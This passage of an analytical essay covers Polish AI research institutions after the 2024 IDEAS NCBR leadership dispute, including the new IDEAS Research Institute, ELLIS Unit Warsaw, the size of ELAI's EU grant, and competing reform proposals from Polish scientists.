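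According to Gdula's interviewer, scientists had written four open letters about the case by the day of the interview. In *Zarząd IS popiera petycję*, the Polish think tank Instytut Sobieskiego backed a letter in which AI researchers and enthusiasts asked the prime minister to explain the changes. On 3 October, Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak (2024) and 38 other holders of awards and scholarships from the weekly *Polityka* asked the government to reverse the decision. They called Sankowski's departure a bad signal to anyone who wanted a scientific career in Poland. They also supported NCN's request for another PLN 300 million in 2025 and warned that without more money able researchers would leave science. Most signatories worked outside computing, in fields such as biology, psychology and history.

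PIIT (2024), a chamber of IT companies, was also worried about how the government ran its main research bodies. It pointed to the staffing crisis at IDEAS NCBR and the dismissal of Alicja Bachmatiuk from the Łukasiewicz Research Network, a group of state applied research institutes. TVP World reported mass resignations at IDEAS NCBR, but didn't say how many people had left or name any of them.

The science ministry defended the selection as "competitive and transparent". Gdula added that IDEAS NCBR had taken in only PLN 170,000 in 2023 and lost PLN 29 million (TVP World reported PLN 28 million). He argued that the state had created a limited company to bring research to market, not to do basic research. He accepted that the company did not exist to make a profit, but he expected it to bring in revenue.

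Revenue of PLN 170,000 is very low for a company that was supposed to commercialise its results, even after only two years. The loss is less damning because it mostly reflects the cost of research. Divided among the 100 researchers the company had by mid-2024, it comes to about PLN 290,000 each, including administrative costs, or somewhat more if the company had fewer researchers in 2023. Gdula had a better point about oversight. As a company, IDEAS NCBR fell outside the state's system for evaluating research institutions, so the ministry could not easily compare its science with a university department's. That was a reason to evaluate the company, but it does not explain why the supervisory board preferred another candidate.

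It is unclear what Trzciński did during the dispute, and no public statement by him about it is known. Sankowski told local media that "all team leaders, experienced people, are outraged by the result of this competition". Trzciński was a team leader, but Sankowski was describing a whole group and may have been generalising. On 22 August 2024 IDEAS NCBR congratulated Trzciński on his title of professor and called him one of its leaders, and in December it was still publishing news about him. Neither item shows whether he had resigned or planned to. His name is not on the letter of 3 October, but that means little because only people with a *Polityka* award or scholarship signed it.

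### The IDEAS Research Institute

That autumn the government promised Sankowski a new institute. Three ministries were to take part, and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, wanted it fully working by 1 January 2025. According to Standerski (2025), a reply to members of parliament by a senior official at the digital ministry, the regulation creating the institute was dated 25 February 2025, and the institute did not begin work until 15 April. The science ministry is not one of its two supervisors. The old company still exists in some form, and announced in January 2026 that it was part of AKCES NCBR.

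Trzciński must have joined the institute after that April, and he was its director of research and development by November 2026. The Sektor 3.0 profile, written after the NeurIPS award, gives his post but not when he took it up.

According to Standerski's reply, in July 2025 the institute had work plans for 2025 and 2026 but no longer-term strategy, no special incentives for researchers, and no formal talks under way with universities. Much of this is normal for an organisation three months old. Its supervisors' powers matter more in the long run. A minister can add a task to the institute's plan or order one outside it. The ministry that commissions work owns the results and decides whether to release them. Academic careers depend on publishing, so frequent use of these powers would make the institute a less attractive employer. There is no evidence yet on how often ministers use them.

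The new legal form resolves Gdula's objection that IDEAS NCBR was not a proper research institute. The scientists who protested in 2024 were complaining about how the state treats the people who run its research bodies. The new form does less to address that complaint, because two ministers now supervise the institute directly.

### ELLIS Unit Warsaw and the case for networks

ELLIS Unit Warsaw fared better in the dispute than the company that first hosted it. It now operates at the IDEAS Research Institute, which Nauka w Polsce describes as the unit's leading centre, and the Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw have been co-hosts since December 2025. With three hosts, the unit depends less on any one of them. Trzciński does not seem to have mentioned this practical advantage of a network.

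The ELLIS network dates from 2018. Its *Resources for Journalists* lists 49 units and more than 2,300 members, with sites in 21 countries. Trzciński has argued only briefly in public for belonging to it. In January 2024 he gave a talk that covered the opportunities ELLIS offers, but IDEAS NCBR's account quotes only his warnings about AI. That July he told Science|Business that joining ELLIS helped Polish applications for EU grants. In November 2026 he said that ELAI, the virtual institute that ELLIS members helped to create, would bring the IDEAS Research Institute and the Warsaw unit shared European funding and contact with leading scientists. He also said that taking part placed them among Europe's leading AI research institutions.

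He is right that membership brings opportunities. One example is ELIAS, an earlier EU-funded network on AI and sustainability that built on ELLIS. According to ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS*, an institution could apply to join the network's virtual research centre only if it already belonged to an ELLIS unit. A Polish university outside the Warsaw unit could not have applied, however good its researchers were.

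ELAI also gives the IDEAS Research Institute, its only Polish partner, real contacts. The consortium includes eight of Europe's ten best centres for AI research by one computer science ranking, among them Oxford, Cambridge and EPFL, where Trzciński took his doctorate. Strong institutions thought the institute worth including, which is some evidence of its quality, but membership does not put it on Oxford's level.

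Researchers can also find good partners outside a formal network like ELLIS. The paper that won the NeurIPS award came from a collaboration with Princeton, and ELLIS has no sites in the United States.

### What ELAI could pay for

The European Commission has allocated €17 million over five years to ELAI, a pilot under RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). The University of Copenhagen leads the project, which has 33 partner institutions and 21 supporting ones from 17 countries, including Japan and Canada. Work is due to start on 1 January 2027, once the participants have signed the grant agreement. The project's research themes include safety, security and efficiency, which is Trzciński's own subject.

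The consortium has not published how it will divide the money. If the 33 partners shared it equally and the supporting institutions received nothing, each would get

$$\frac{€17{,}000{,}000}{33 \times 5} \approx €103{,}000 \text{ a year.}$$

The lead university will probably take more than an equal share for running the project, leaving less for the others. ELAI's predecessor, ELIAS, had €11 million for 35 partners over four years, or about €79,000 per partner per year, so ELAI is somewhat more generous but on a similar scale.

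At 4.3 złoty to the euro, roughly the rate TVP World used in 2024, €103,000 is about PLN 440,000. IDEAS NCBR spent more than 60 times as much in 2023. The money would pay ten doctoral students the minimum starting stipend for a year, or raise the pay of about 27 students from that stipend to the minimum wage, excluding employers' contributions. That would make a real difference to one group of doctoral students, but it would not let the institute compete with technology companies for experienced researchers.

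The institute may not be free to spend the money on salaries in this way. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a 2026 call for a distributed "European AI Institute" that closely resembles ELAI, and ELAI probably won that competition. The institute described in the call would support joint research projects, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, with some of the researchers and students under joint supervision. Joint supervision could help Warsaw more than the money does, because a student could work with a leading group abroad while staying in a Polish doctoral programme. It could also make it easier for that group to hire the student afterwards.

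For computing, €103,000 a year is about as much as the cloud credits that the University of Warsaw received from Google.org for a two-year project. This is useful for experiments with small simulated robots but far too little for training large language models. Larger resources would have to come from elsewhere in RAISE. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) set out a €107 million pilot and €600 million for researchers' computing time at AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres that the EU wants to build. A year later, Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) reported that the gigafactory plan had stalled.

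Companies may fill part of the gap. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first organisations to pledge support for RAISE. This support can be computing capacity or access to AI models. It is unknown how much of it will reach ELAI, or Warsaw.

Trzciński's statement about shared funding is accurate, but the sum is small unless the institute gets far more than an equal share. He made his remarks in the institute's own press release, as a director of both bodies that he said would benefit, and the institute had little reason to mention that the grant is modest. The new contacts, and any further grants they lead to, are likely to be worth more to Warsaw than the €17 million.

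### Two proposals from other scientists

In his known statements, Trzciński has not proposed a reform of his own or said which institutions should change or what the state should fund first. Others have made more detailed proposals.

Leszek Pacholski, the former rector of the University of Wrocław, wants a new institute modeled on Stanford or Israel's Weizmann Institute. He told Nauka w Polsce in June 2026 that its main purpose would be to stop talented people from emigrating. He wants to build it from scratch, and contrasts this with the Łukasiewicz network, which the state assembled from existing institutes under a shared name. He thinks most research institutes serve today's economy, while the new one would train people to start companies.

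Pacholski's model is the South Korean institute that became KAIST. American funders helped pay for it on condition that it followed rules drawn up by a commission under Frederick Terman, often called the father of Silicon Valley. Pacholski thinks those rules, above all independence from day-to-day politics, mattered more than the money. He believes Korea's technological success would have looked quite different without the institute, though he does not claim that it created Samsung. His belief is hard to test because South Korea was changing in many other ways at the same time.

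IDEAS NCBR is a more recent Polish example. It was also a new institution, and it attracted more than 100 researchers in about three years. A dispute over one appointment then set off mass resignations, which supports Pacholski's argument for independence but also shows that being new does not by itself protect an institution. If Pacholski means to fund his institute with public money, he would need to explain how it could remain independent of ministers.

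The informatics committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences (Komitet Informatyki PAN) would rather build on universities. In its open letter of December 2024, it asked for enough money to triple the number of computing students at the best public universities, from engineering degrees to doctorates. It also asked for a dedicated programme of basic research in computing, especially AI and cybersecurity, and for seats for academics on the bodies that set national strategy, such as the digital ministry's AI council. It called for planning at least 30 years ahead, whichever party is in power.

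The committee recommended that half of research money go to work likely to produce results quickly, a quarter to longer-term and riskier work, and a quarter to ideas that will probably fail. The NeurIPS paper illustrates the case for funding such ideas, because NCN helped fund a test of very deep networks after earlier attempts had mostly disappointed.

The plan to triple student numbers is harder to defend. The committee blamed the shortage of places on a lack of teachers, which it attributed to industry paying several times more than universities. Yet its list of demands includes no target for academic pay and no estimate of the total cost. Unless salaries rise first, universities would have roughly the same number of teachers for three times as many students.

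Trzciński and the committee agree most closely on basic research. A year after the committee's letter, he called it underfunded. A dedicated programme could benefit his groups at both the university and the institute, but if the government paid for it from NCN's existing budget, researchers in other fields would lose grants. The IDEAS Research Institute and the universities may also compete for the same money, since Standerski said the institute planned to seek project funding from NCN and Horizon Europe. ELAI's grant has the advantage of taking nothing from the Polish science budget.

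Pacholski's plan is harder to fit alongside Trzciński's institute, because both would compete for state support and for the few AI researchers who could lead a group anywhere in the world. Poland would gain if Pacholski's institute brought such people home from London or California, but not if it mostly hired them from IDEAS and the Warsaw universities.
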